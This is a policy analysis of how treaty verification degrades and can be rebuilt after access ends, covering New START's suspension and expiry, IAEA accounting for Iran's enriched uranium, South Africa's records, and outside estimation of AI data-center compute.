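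The United States ended the pause in June 2022 and announced on 8 August that it intended to inspect a Russian site. Russia promptly exempted all its facilities from inspection, citing a treaty provision for temporary exemptions. It said American travel and visa restrictions prevented its inspectors from reaching the United States. Washington replied that nothing stopped them from coming and that the provision was meant for specific problems at particular sites. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the joint commission four days before it was due to start and refused to set a new date.

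The drone strikes came the next month. Russia's Defence Ministry, as reported by the Russian state outlet RT, said drones attacked the Dyagilevo and Engels airfields on 5 December, killing three servicemen and slightly damaging two aircraft. It said another raid on Engels on 26 December killed three people but damaged no aircraft.

In January 2023, the United States found Russia in non-compliance because it had refused inspections and failed to convene the commission. NATO then called on Russia to admit inspectors. On 21 February, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty but not withdrawing from it. A week later, Russia stopped sending data and notifications under the treaty. It said it would keep to the numerical limits and continue to give notice of missile launches under a separate agreement from 1988.

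### The reasons Russia gave

Putin said the West was "directly involved" in Ukraine's attempts to strike the bomber bases, and that NATO specialists had helped equip and update the drones. "And now they also want to inspect our defence facilities?" he asked, according to the Kremlin's transcript (2023). The same day, the Russian Foreign Ministry accused the United States of trying to "probe the protection" of sites covered by the treaty. Neither statement included evidence of American involvement.

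The transparency–security trade-off applied here only in part. American inspectors at Engels might have noticed how Russia defended the base against drones, but they would have learned little about its location, which Russia had been declaring for years.

Russia also justified the suspension by saying that the United States wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on it in Ukraine and was expanding its missile defences, and that travel restrictions made inspections one-sided. Putin also wanted any future discussion of the treaty to take account of British and French nuclear weapons.

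An older Russian complaint was that the United States had wrongly stopped counting 101 launchers and bombers, mainly 56 launchers on submarines and 41 B-52H bombers that it claimed to have converted, according to Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026). The United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers in March 2023, so if Russia was right, the American total was about 100 over the limit. Washington rejected the accusation.

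The Foreign Ministry based its legal case on a "fundamental change of circumstances" and a "material breach" by the United States. Unlike Iran, Russia openly said it was suspending the agreement. New START has a procedure for withdrawal but none for suspension, according to the Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia’s New START Suspension*. General treaty law allows one party to suspend a treaty if the other has seriously broken it, so much of Russia's case depended on whether the United States had miscounted its launchers or obstructed Russian inspectors. The United States denied both and called the suspension "legally invalid".

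### Whether the strikes caused the suspension

Russia had already ended inspections before the strikes, so the strikes cannot have caused it to do so. CNN (2023) wrote that the suspension in some ways continued "an uneasy status quo", and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described it as official confirmation of existing Russian policy. The main change was that Russia also stopped sharing data and notifications, and the strikes may have contributed to that decision.

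The strikes don't explain the suspension's timing very well, however. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) came out on 8 February, after both December raids. It cited the strikes as a reason to refuse inspections but still affirmed Russia's "unwavering commitment" to the treaty. Less than two weeks later, Putin introduced the suspension as a reply to NATO's call for inspections, which he treated as an ultimatum.

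Russia's terms for returning also suggest wider aims. Putin wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Ending American support might have reduced the strikes, but it would also have helped Russia win the war. *Putin's address* (2023), from the Polish research institute OSW, interpreted the speech as an attempt to blackmail the West.

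The attacks probably made Russia less willing to reopen its bases, and they gave Putin an argument he could easily explain to the public. But the broader conflict over Ukraine better explains the suspension, since it had deadlocked the inspections dispute before any drones reached Engels.

### The American reply

Inspections and data exchanges ran in both directions, so the United States could respond by restricting them too. In March 2023, it withheld its six-monthly data. From 1 June, it also stopped notifying Russia of the status and location of its missiles and launchers, withheld telemetry, and suspended Russian inspections. The U.S. State Department called these steps "lawful countermeasures" in *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), meaning that they would otherwise have broken the treaty but were permitted as a way to press Russia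 to comply.

Withholding information from Russia did not work as pressure, perhaps because Russia could do without it. The United States also made some of that information public in May 2023, when it voluntarily published its overall totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads, although Russia had not published its own.

American officials reported to Congress each year on whether Russia was complying. Their findings became less reassuring as they received less information.

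| Year covered | American finding |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Russia was in compliance |
| 2022 | Russia had broken its duties on inspections and the commission |
| 2023 | Russia was still in non-compliance, with no finding that it had materially breached the main limits |
| 2024 | Russia was still in non-compliance and "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year |

*Trust Without Verification* (Schneider 2022) quotes the first of these findings, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* summarises the third. The change does not show that Russia was adding warheads. In the report on 2024, officials had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits but could not rule out a small excess.

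### What satellites could replace

Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers fairly well, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) judged that each side could probably still monitor the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but that confidence about deployed warheads would fall over time without notifications and inspections.

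The loss of information was less abrupt because American inspectors had been visiting Russian bases since the 1990s, under New START and an earlier treaty. Analysts therefore knew how the bases worked and how many warheads particular missiles had carried. But this information was becoming outdated. The last inspections were in early 2020, the last Russian declaration gave figures for September 2022, and the last notification under the treaty arrived in February 2023. Russia could add warheads to its existing missiles without building anything visible to satellites.

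Russia's last declaration listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so two more would have violated the treaty. To detect a violation that small, American analysts would have needed an estimate accurate to about 0.1%.

Notifications had helped keep the warhead count up to date. If Russia put a missile into storage or a submarine into long-term maintenance, its warheads usually stopped counting toward the total. Satellite images might show the submarine in dock, but the State Department says satellites alone could not supply all this information. It also admits that restoring inspections and data sharing would not have removed every doubt about the exact number of warheads.

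Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, had argued that satellites, aircraft and radars let the United States monitor Russia's forces closely. Schneider objected that her argument also relied on Russian data and notifications, which had stopped. He was right about the warhead count, but losing this information did not much affect the military balance. The State Department concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security. Each country had well over a thousand warheads deployed, so a few more would matter little, unlike in Iran, where enough uranium for a single bomb would matter a great deal.

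### The bombers parked in the open

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked bomber bases in Russia with drones it had smuggled into the country. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) gives an estimate of 11 strategic bombers destroyed. *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025) lists at least seven large Tu-95MS bombers among the losses. Russia could still retaliate against a nuclear attack, because bombers made up only 12–13% of its nuclear delivery systems and the rest were missiles on land and at sea.

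Some commentators said New START had exposed the aircraft. Michael Flynn, a former US national security adviser, wrote that they "HAVE to be out in full view due to nuclear treaty obligations", according to Asianet Newsable. bne IntelliNews' *START missile treaty exposed Russia’s nuclear bombers to Ukrainian drone attack* similarly argued that the treaty required Russia to base bombers where satellites could see them.

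The treaty required Russia to keep deployed bombers at air bases and not to hide them in ways that would prevent verification, but it expressly allowed "environmental shelters". Starchak says Russia could have put the aircraft in hangars to protect them from the weather, as long as the United States could still count them. It is less clear whether the exception would have covered bunkers strong enough to stop drones. Even so, Russia had suspended the treaty more than two years before the attack, so the treaty gave it little reason to leave the bombers outside.

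Starchak offers better explanations. Russian commanders had discussed shelters since the 2022 raids but did not expect anyone to attack part of the nuclear arsenal. They also worried that hangars would slow take-offs and limit aircraft to a few airfields. The defence industry, meanwhile, was slow to produce any shelters. A few days before the June attack, the defence minister was looking at a model of a semi-open fabric hangar that would not have stopped a drone. After the attack, Russia still parked many Tu-95s almost wingtip to wingtip at Ukrainka in the far east, according to Trench Art's *91% of Russia's Bear Bombers Are Parked Wing-to-Wing at 1 Base*.

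By June 2025, Russia had no inspections left to cancel in response to the attack on its bombers. Starchak thought Russia might instead replace the lost aircraft with other nuclear forces, which the treaty permitted within its limits. Without data or inspections, the United States would find it harder to tell such replacements from a larger build-up.

### The end of the treaty

In September 2025, three months after Spiderweb, Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer is further evidence that the attacks on the bombers were not driving Russian policy, although keeping to the limits would not have let inspectors back onto the bases.

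President Trump made no commitment. He wanted a new agreement that included China, but China refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The United States and Russia had already used the one extension the treaty allowed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The day before, Russia said both sides were "no longer bound by any obligations" under it, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia says it no longer considers itself bound by limits* (2026).

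Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When asked whether the United States and Russia had agreed to keep observing the treaty's terms during negotiations, the White House press secretary replied "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). The two countries did agree to resume high-level military talks. But on 28 September 2026, the Kremlin was still complaining that negotiations on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

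The treaty's expiry ended its ban on interfering with satellites and hiding weapons from them, so satellite monitoring, the remaining means of checking, now has less legal protection. According to NTI, it also ended the US government's duty to certify annually to the Senate that its satellites and other sensors were good enough to monitor Russian compliance. Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, said "the real loss will be a loss of transparency", according to NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*.

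In the same report, Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists warned that each country might add hundreds of warheads to its missiles because it feared the other was doing the same. Gottemoeller told a Senate committee in February 2026 that Russia could pull ahead in such a race if the United States started to expand its deployed forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

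## Whether lost knowledge can be rebuilt

If Russia and the United States resumed inspections, they could recover most of the lost knowledge fairly quickly. Each would declare its forces again, and inspectors would choose missiles and count the warheads on them. A warhead limit applies to what a country has deployed now, so the number it had during the gap would matter little. Nuclear safeguards are harder to restart, because inspectors also have to establish that nobody removed uranium while they were away.

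### How inspectors keep the record

Continuity of knowledge saves inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. They weigh a container of uranium, measure its enrichment, note its number and seal it. If the number matches and the seal is intact at the next visit, the old measurement is still valid. Cameras cover what inspectors can't seal, such as a hall where staff move containers, and the pictures should agree with the plant's records of those movements. Inspectors still count the containers and remeasure some, because a count alone would miss a container that somebody had refilled with less enriched uranium.

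The record can become less reliable before continuity is lost, for example when a camera fails and nobody can get in to check it. According to Crisis Group, Grossi told the board during the earlier dispute over monitoring equipment in Iran that the agency's confidence in its continuity of knowledge was declining. In November 2026, he wrote that the agency had lost continuity over Iran's highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

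To rebuild the lost knowledge, inspectors would have to measure everything again, compare the result with their last measurement before the gap, and explain any difference. Restarting the cameras would not be enough. If somebody took a container out of a store in July 2025, a camera installed in 2027 would film the store without it, and a new seal would show only that nobody had opened the door since the inspectors closed it.

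### The material balance

The comparison uses a simple equation:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Receipts include whatever a plant has produced, and shipments include measured waste and known losses. A store that starts the month with 100 kg, receives 10 kg and ships 5 kg should then hold 105 kg. If inspectors measure 104.8 kg, 0.2 kg is unaccounted for. This is no cause for alarm if their measurements could be wrong by 0.5 kg.

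The method needs a verified opening inventory, which Iran's uranium has and the world's AI chips do not. It also needs reliable figures for everything that happened afterwards. Suppose inspectors return to Iran and measure 390 kg of the uranium enriched up to 60%, and Iran reports no production or transfers since the strikes. The balance is 440.9 + 0 − 0 − 390 = 50.9 kg unaccounted for. That much uranium could contain 30.5 kg of uranium-235, which is more than a significant quantity. Iran says the bombs destroyed it. These invented histories would all leave inspectors with the same 390 kg:

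| History | Destroyed by bombs | Enriched since the strikes | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's account is true | 50.9 kg | 0 | 0 |
| Iran hid part of the old stock | 5.9 kg | 0 | 45 kg |
| Iran secretly made more and hid it | 50.9 kg | 45 kg | 45 kg |

A hidden 45 kg would contain 27 kg of uranium-235, just over a significant quantity. Inspectors cannot use the equation to distinguish these histories because it has one result and several unknowns. Even a perfect balance would not rule out a hidden stock, because inspectors would find all 440.9 kg in place if Iran had enriched and hidden another 45 kg without touching the old stock.

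Inspectors can test for secret production by checking the uranium that would have fed the centrifuges. The uranium-235 entering a plant must equal the amount leaving in the product and waste. If the feed is enriched to 5% and the waste still contains 1%, making 45 kg of uranium enriched to 60% takes about 664 kg of feed and leaves 619 kg of waste. That would use about 11% of Iran's stock enriched up to 5%, which was 6,024.4 kg in June 2025. Inspectors would notice the loss if they could measure the stock, but they have lost track of this uranium too. This is one reason the less enriched material matters, although it is much further from weapons grade.

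### How uncertain Iran's stockpile is

At 60% enrichment, the 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. One significant quantity is 41.7 kg of the uranium, about 9.5% of the stock. To rule out the loss of that much, inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the stock, which is easy in an orderly store but difficult in a collapsed tunnel. If they confirmed 200 kg at Isfahan and found nothing elsewhere, the other 240.9 kg would amount to nearly six significant quantities.

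The uncertainty in the starting figure is small by comparison. The 8 kg that inspectors had not verified contains at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. The IAEA could estimate this amount because its inspectors had been in the plants recently. An estimate covering a longer period would be less reliable, because Iran might have changed how it ran the plants.

By mid-November 2026, inspectors had missed about 17 monthly checks on this uranium. Even if they later found the whole stock, they could not recover the early warning those checks were meant to provide.

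Because of the rubble, the amount of nuclear material that remains is unknown. Mohammed (2026), in *Grossi*, reports Iran's position that the bombing blocked every route to the underground sites. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile was still near the Isfahan enrichment plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. This is plausible, since heavy rubble also makes uranium hard to remove. But by February 2026 the agency had seen activity at Isfahan, Natanz and Fordow and could not confirm its purpose, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

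Iran may also have dispersed some of the uranium under the "special measures" that its foreign minister promised. Moving intact containers does not change the total amount of uranium, and inspectors could measure it if Iran showed them where the containers were. Without that help, inspectors who found an empty room could not tell whether Iran had moved the uranium to safety or diverted it.

Material lost in the strikes is harder to account for. Uranium hexafluoride is a solid at room temperature, but if a container breaks, it reacts with moisture in the air and can spread through dust, concrete and soil. Inspectors could sample the debris and estimate how much uranium it holds, but the margin of error might be wide. If they concluded that an explosion had scattered between 10 and 60 kg, the 50 kg range alone would exceed a significant quantity.

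The missing centrifuge count makes the receipts in the equation uncertain. Since 2021, Iran could have made centrifuges that inspectors never saw installed, and it could use them to enrich uranium at a site the agency does not know about. Iran says it has stopped enriching, which would make the figure for new production zero. To check this, inspectors would need to know how many centrifuges Iran built and where they are now.

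### Ways to reconstruct the past

The special report that Iran owes the agency would give inspectors a specific account to test. In November 2025, the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna blamed the lack of any verification at the bombed sites on the missing report. Even a false report commits the state to amounts and places that other evidence may later contradict. An early report is more useful because the state has less time to fit its story to what inspectors are likely to find.

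Operating records show how much uranium went into a plant, how much came out and when the machines were running. Inspectors can compare these records with independent evidence such as electricity use. Interviews help where the records have gaps or seem odd, since staff may remember a breakdown or an unusual loss. But staff who fear punishment may repeat the official account.

Environmental samples revealed uranium processing in Syria but not its scale. They would be harder to interpret in Iran, where explosions may have spread particles of uranium enriched to 60% around the sites. Finding one of these particles nearby would therefore reveal little about where people had handled the material. A particle enriched well above 60% would be harder for Iran to explain.

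*Nuclear archaeology* means inferring past production from lasting physical traces. In a reactor built with graphite, neutrons change the impurities in the graphite, so samples can indicate how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime. At an enrichment plant, the best trace is often the depleted uranium. Its quantity and how much uranium-235 it still contains limit how much enriched uranium the plant could have made.

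These techniques measure what a plant produced, not where the product went. They would add little for Iran's declared plants, where inspectors followed production until June 2025. They would be more useful if inspectors gained access to an undeclared plant and needed to know whether it had ever run.

### South Africa's records

South Africa built six nuclear devices and the uranium core of a seventh, then dismantled them before inspectors arrived. By 6 September 1991, ten days before its safeguards agreement took effect, it had melted down the uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. Its first declaration did not mention the weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center.

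The agency had to establish whether South Africa had declared all the uranium its enrichment plants had ever made. Inspectors call a declaration *correct* if the listed material exists and *complete* if nothing is missing from the list. They could check correctness by measuring the uranium. Former inspectors recall having to reconstruct about 15 years of production to check completeness, in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from PNNL, an American government laboratory.

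The inspectors could do so only because South Africa had kept far more records than it had to. Safeguards agreements require a state to preserve records for five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. South Africa first offered the operating records of its pilot enrichment plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium. The inspectors said these were not enough. They then obtained the plant's accounts, its electricity data since 1980 and the records of a second enrichment plant, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992).

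The uranium-235 balance for the pilot plant did not add up. Its managers had measured the enriched product carefully but paid much less attention to the depleted uranium, which they considered almost worthless. They had also been unwilling to interrupt production to drain equipment for a proper count. The discrepancy could therefore have come from poor bookkeeping or from hidden weapons material.

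The agency asked how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced. An enrichment expert worked through the operating history and estimated the losses. Some came from chemical reactions peculiar to the plant, and he told PNNL that the team would have had no chance without the South African scientists who had worked on the problem. He made his estimate before he knew how much South Africa had declared, so he could not have adjusted it to match, even unconsciously.

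The inspectors also checked whether the records were genuine. Forensic agencies from several countries, including the FBI, dated samples of the paper and ink and reached the same results. The team also measured some of the waste, which was in thousands of drums.

In September 1993, the agency concluded that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the pilot plant could have made. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), further work on the records had also greatly reduced the discrepancy in the plant's uranium-235 balance. The enrichment expert later said that such a balance was impossible because almost all the material was in the waste. His estimate of the plant's capacity is therefore stronger evidence than the balance. The agency still had to resolve a discrepancy at the second plant, which was designed to make only low enriched uranium.

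### What the inspectors did not find

During the first year of this work, South Africa was still hiding why it had made the uranium. In 1992, the inspectors visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert. Their hosts told them that a building there was an air force store and workshop. The team took samples and reported no evidence of nuclear testing.

In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme. The agency then learned that South Africa had completed two test shafts at Vastrap in 1976 and 1977. South Africa had abandoned the site before it had enough uranium for a device, so samples could hardly have revealed a test. The visit shows that inspectors can misunderstand a place if their hosts mislead them, even when they can go wherever they ask.

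The accounting did give a clue. The team's leader later recalled that South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed, and that the agency would have had to raise the question of weapons itself if De Klerk had not spoken. But the agency expressed no such suspicion in its 1992 report.

After the disclosure, South Africa gave the inspectors much more help. It promised in writing to admit them at any time and place, and let them interview the main people involved. The inspectors compared the weapons makers' records with those of the Atomic Energy Corporation and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had come back. They also matched the numbers on surviving bomb parts to the logbooks for each weapon. In less than two years, the agency made 22 trips and carried out more than 150 inspections.

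South Africa had no records of the natural and depleted uranium it had used in experimental devices, or of how it had dismantled the first device. It had destroyed most of the programme's classified documents by the day before De Klerk's speech. In 1992, it also refused to name its foreign suppliers of uranium. These gaps did not prevent the agency from accounting for the highly enriched uranium, which mattered most.

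The inspectors then helped destroy evidence. They recommended that South Africa keep its remaining weapons records for three months, in case the inspectors had more questions, and then destroy the records so nobody could use them to build a bomb. The team's leader recalled filling trucks with papers and burning them in the desert. The agency kept his notes.

### What inspectors could recover in Iran

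Inspectors would start with better information in Iran than they had in South Africa, because they had measured Iran's main stockpile until just before the strikes. But South Africa had given up its weapons, and nobody was threatening to bomb what the inspectors found. Iran has not agreed to a comparable settlement, and the attacks may have destroyed some of its records as well as its plants.

Inspectors could most easily rebuild their knowledge of the uranium in surviving containers. Wherever it is now, they could weigh it, check its enrichment and compare the results with their earlier measurements. If they found nearly all 440.9 kg, they could probably conclude that Iran had not diverted a significant quantity from that stock, even after a long gap in monitoring.

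For other quantities, inspectors could at best set upper and lower limits. They could estimate the uranium lost in an explosion from the debris and the fate of nearby containers. They could narrow the range for the number of centrifuges by using purchases of special materials, workshop records and what staff remember. But an estimate for the known workshops would not rule out an unknown one. In Syria, inspectors found the reactor's fuel 19 years after the bombing only because a new government led them to it.

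Some evidence is permanently lost. Inspectors who return later cannot establish who entered an unwatched tunnel in July 2025 if nobody recorded it and the visitors left no trace. A state can also destroy evidence by moving material, as North Korea did in 1994 when it unloaded the fuel from its reactor before inspectors could make the measurements they needed. Clearing a bombed building could remove the evidence of how much uranium had been inside.

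Records will also become harder to obtain. Under the five-year rule, Iran has to keep its accounts from June 2025 only until June 2030. It could keep them longer, as South Africa did, but the agency cannot count on that. By then, the people who remember what happened may have left or died.

### How closing also hurts Iran

Missing uranium can count against Iran even if nobody shows that it went into a bomb. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA defines diversion to include removing nuclear material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown". If Iran could not prove its explanation for the missing 50.9 kg in the earlier example, it would remain under suspicion even if that explanation was true.

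The agency needs enough evidence to give other governments credible assurance, though not absolute proof, which it says is impossible. Iran has withheld that evidence for every damaged plant. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi said in November 2026 that the lack of information was bad for everyone, "starting with Iran", because the country calls its programme peaceful but does not let inspectors verify this.

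In the same report, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the agency probably wanted to inspect the damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. There is no evidence that this is the agency's aim, but the findings that would clear Iran of diversion could also show how well the weapons had worked.

Iran can make its uranium easier to account for later without telling anyone where it is now. Its own staff could weigh whatever they recover, photograph the containers, keep samples of the debris and date every record. Foreign governments would have no reason to trust these records while Iran kept them secret. But if Iran later opened its sites, inspectors could test the records in much the same way as they tested South Africa's. Without such records, Iran may one day be unable to prove a true claim that uranium was lost in the bombing, just as Iraq could not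 prove that it had secretly destroyed weapons in 1991.

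## What a rival can see of AI compute without the host's help

If a country stopped sharing information about its data centers, a rival would have no verified count of its AI chips and would have to rely on what it could learn from outside. The rival would want to know where each data center is, how large it is, what it is running and how capable the resulting AI model is. The location might be enough for a rival that had already decided on sabotage, but one still deciding whether to attack would care more about the model's capability, which is much harder to judge from a distance.

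### What a refusal would remove

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each meant to check a state's declarations about its AI compute without relying on the others. Most require equipment or people inside the data center.

AI chips could help check their own use. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could make the chip sign a record of the code and data behind each model. This would be the most detailed evidence, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist tampering by a government that controls them. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. A host that stopped cooperating could also withhold the records. Chips that stop working without regular permission might still restrain such a host, but a rival would learn little from them.

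A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and analysts compare it with what the declared work should produce. Tapping every link would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware that connects the chips. The analysts need either unencrypted data or a key, so the host could end the check by withdrawing the key, even if the tap stayed in place.

Analog sensors measure things like power use and temperature, which a verifier can use to estimate how much computing the chips did. The verifier would first rerun random parts of the declared work on chips it trusts, to check whether the results match. It would then compare the computing that all the declared work needed with the estimate from the sensors. If the readings imply 1,000 hours of chip time and the declared jobs needed 900, the host has to explain the other 100, unless they fall within the margin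 of error. Without a declaration, the verifier has nothing to compare the readings with.

Staff are another source of information. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini listed 1,254, which suggests that keeping a large project secret would depend on many people. A foreign government doesn't need the host's permission to invite whistleblowers to come forward, much as the United States has offered a reward for information about Iran's nuclear programme. But verifiers would need the host's consent to interview staff, or to hold the regular meetings with them that Baker and colleagues recommend to stop employers from silencing people. AI may take over some of the work, leaving fewer people who could talk.

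National intelligence, which includes agents, intercepted messages and hacking, is the only one of the six that a rival could run entirely without the host's help. Nobody knows how reliable it would be, and other countries would struggle to check what an intelligence service told them.

A host that refused inspections would also block the verification methods closest to being ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if they were allowed in. They thought engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they examined need years of research. They suggest making up for missing technology with more physical access, which a closed host would not grant.

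*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, five of which need little or no access. These are satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. If the host refused inspections, a rival would have to rely much more heavily on these supplements.

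### Finding a data center

Large AI data centers are conspicuous because they produce so much heat. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, describes in its *Methodology* three features it looks for in satellite images: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. A warehouse or factory may have one of these but is unlikely to have all three.

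Data centers also take long enough to build that a rival has time to notice them. At Horinger in Inner Mongolia, workers began clearing land for a Huawei data center in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Anyone checking images of the area every few months would have had many chances to spot it.

Infrared images can show heat that a building's appearance does not reveal, and Wasil and colleagues consider them especially promising for finding concealed sites. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to help tell whether a data center is operating. A foreign rival could not count on flying drones over a closed country, but it could use satellites, which need no permission.

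The main limit on what a rival can see is the size of the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones are harder to identify because they use cooling equipment that is common on ordinary buildings. In the test behind this figure, an image classifier recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold depends on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and other sources.

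Electricity records could narrow the search because data centers draw a large, steady supply of power, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, the largest of which use up to 500 MW. A rival would also have to get the records, and Wasil and colleagues assume that this could require spying.

Researchers using open sources have already located a large share of the world's AI compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered about 45% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Koopmanschap and Barten cited an earlier figure in July of 15% of the world's leading AI chips. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the rise suggests that many data centers were missing because researchers had not got to them yet, not because anyone had hidden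 them.

Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where researchers can also read local building and air-quality permits. News reports and company announcements provide many of the first leads. A government trying to hide its data centers could cut off much of this information, so the 45% is a poor guide to what outsiders would find there.

Commercial images also depend on companies' willingness to sell them. Researchers were still publishing new satellite findings about Iranian sites in September and November 2026, so the war that began in February had not stopped the supply altogether. Buyers may still have been refused some images or had to wait for them. A rival with its own satellites would depend less on these companies.

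### Following the chips

A rival could also try to trace where the chips went. Scher and Thiergart think this is more promising than hunting for secret data centers. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, which makes production easier to watch. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a rival that looked only for one enormous building could miss a large project.

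Customs records may show an unusual rise in imports of AI chips, and banks may notice large payments for them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

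They use that number as a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding. There may be no such cluster, since the missing chips may be spread among thousands of ordinary buyers. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is.

Customs records are less useful if the host makes its own chips, as China does. Outsiders can then estimate production from the supply of an input the factory needs. Epoch AI has done this for Huawei using high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. It estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Outsiders can use such a calculation to put an upper bound on how much compute a closed country could have, even if they can't locate any of it.

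Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a host could hide a facility equivalent to between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They do not estimate the probability of finding such a facility or how long the search would take. A rival could therefore judge a hidden site unlikely but would have trouble estimating its probability.

The Horinger data center would fall within that range if it were hidden. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A hidden site of this size could still matter if several such sites worked together or if the dangerous work needed less compute than the biggest known projects have.

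### From cooling fans to chips

To estimate a data center's size, Epoch AI first counts the cooling units and measures them in satellite images. Data on hundreds of cooling products show how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. This gives the *IT power*, meaning the power available to the computing equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

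The overhead allows for heat from sources such as lighting and power supplies. The researchers estimate the number of chips by dividing the power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the power for servers and the network. They usually infer the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases. They then convert the total into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same rated computing speed.

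The estimate for Horinger in August 2026 was 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 476 per megawatt. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that range is 121 to 238 MW, or about 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents if the ratio of chips to power is right.

That ratio is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents from 237 MW at a Google site in Nebraska, or about 840 per megawatt. If a rival wrongly assumed that Horinger had Google's mix of chips, it would estimate 143,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000, and photographs of the cooling equipment would not reveal the mistake.

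Photographs also don't show how many of the racks inside contain chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% do, the reported rate for the wider Horinger district. If all of them did, the estimate would rise to about 107,000. A closed host would have no reason to keep publishing occupancy rates.

Training capacity is even harder to estimate because chips rarely work at their full rated speed. They lose time to poor software and to waiting for data from other chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", so Huawei's chips may do less useful work than their rated speed implies. A site's owner may also use only some of its chips to train a model and the rest to serve customers.

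The next table estimates how much training Horinger could do in 90 days. The power and chip figures come from Epoch AI's estimate and its margin of error. The two percentages are invented.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 121 MW | 170 MW | 238 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 58,000 | 81,000 | 113,000 |
| Share of rated speed achieved | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Share of the site used for training | 50% | 75% | 100% |
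| Operations in 90 days | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |

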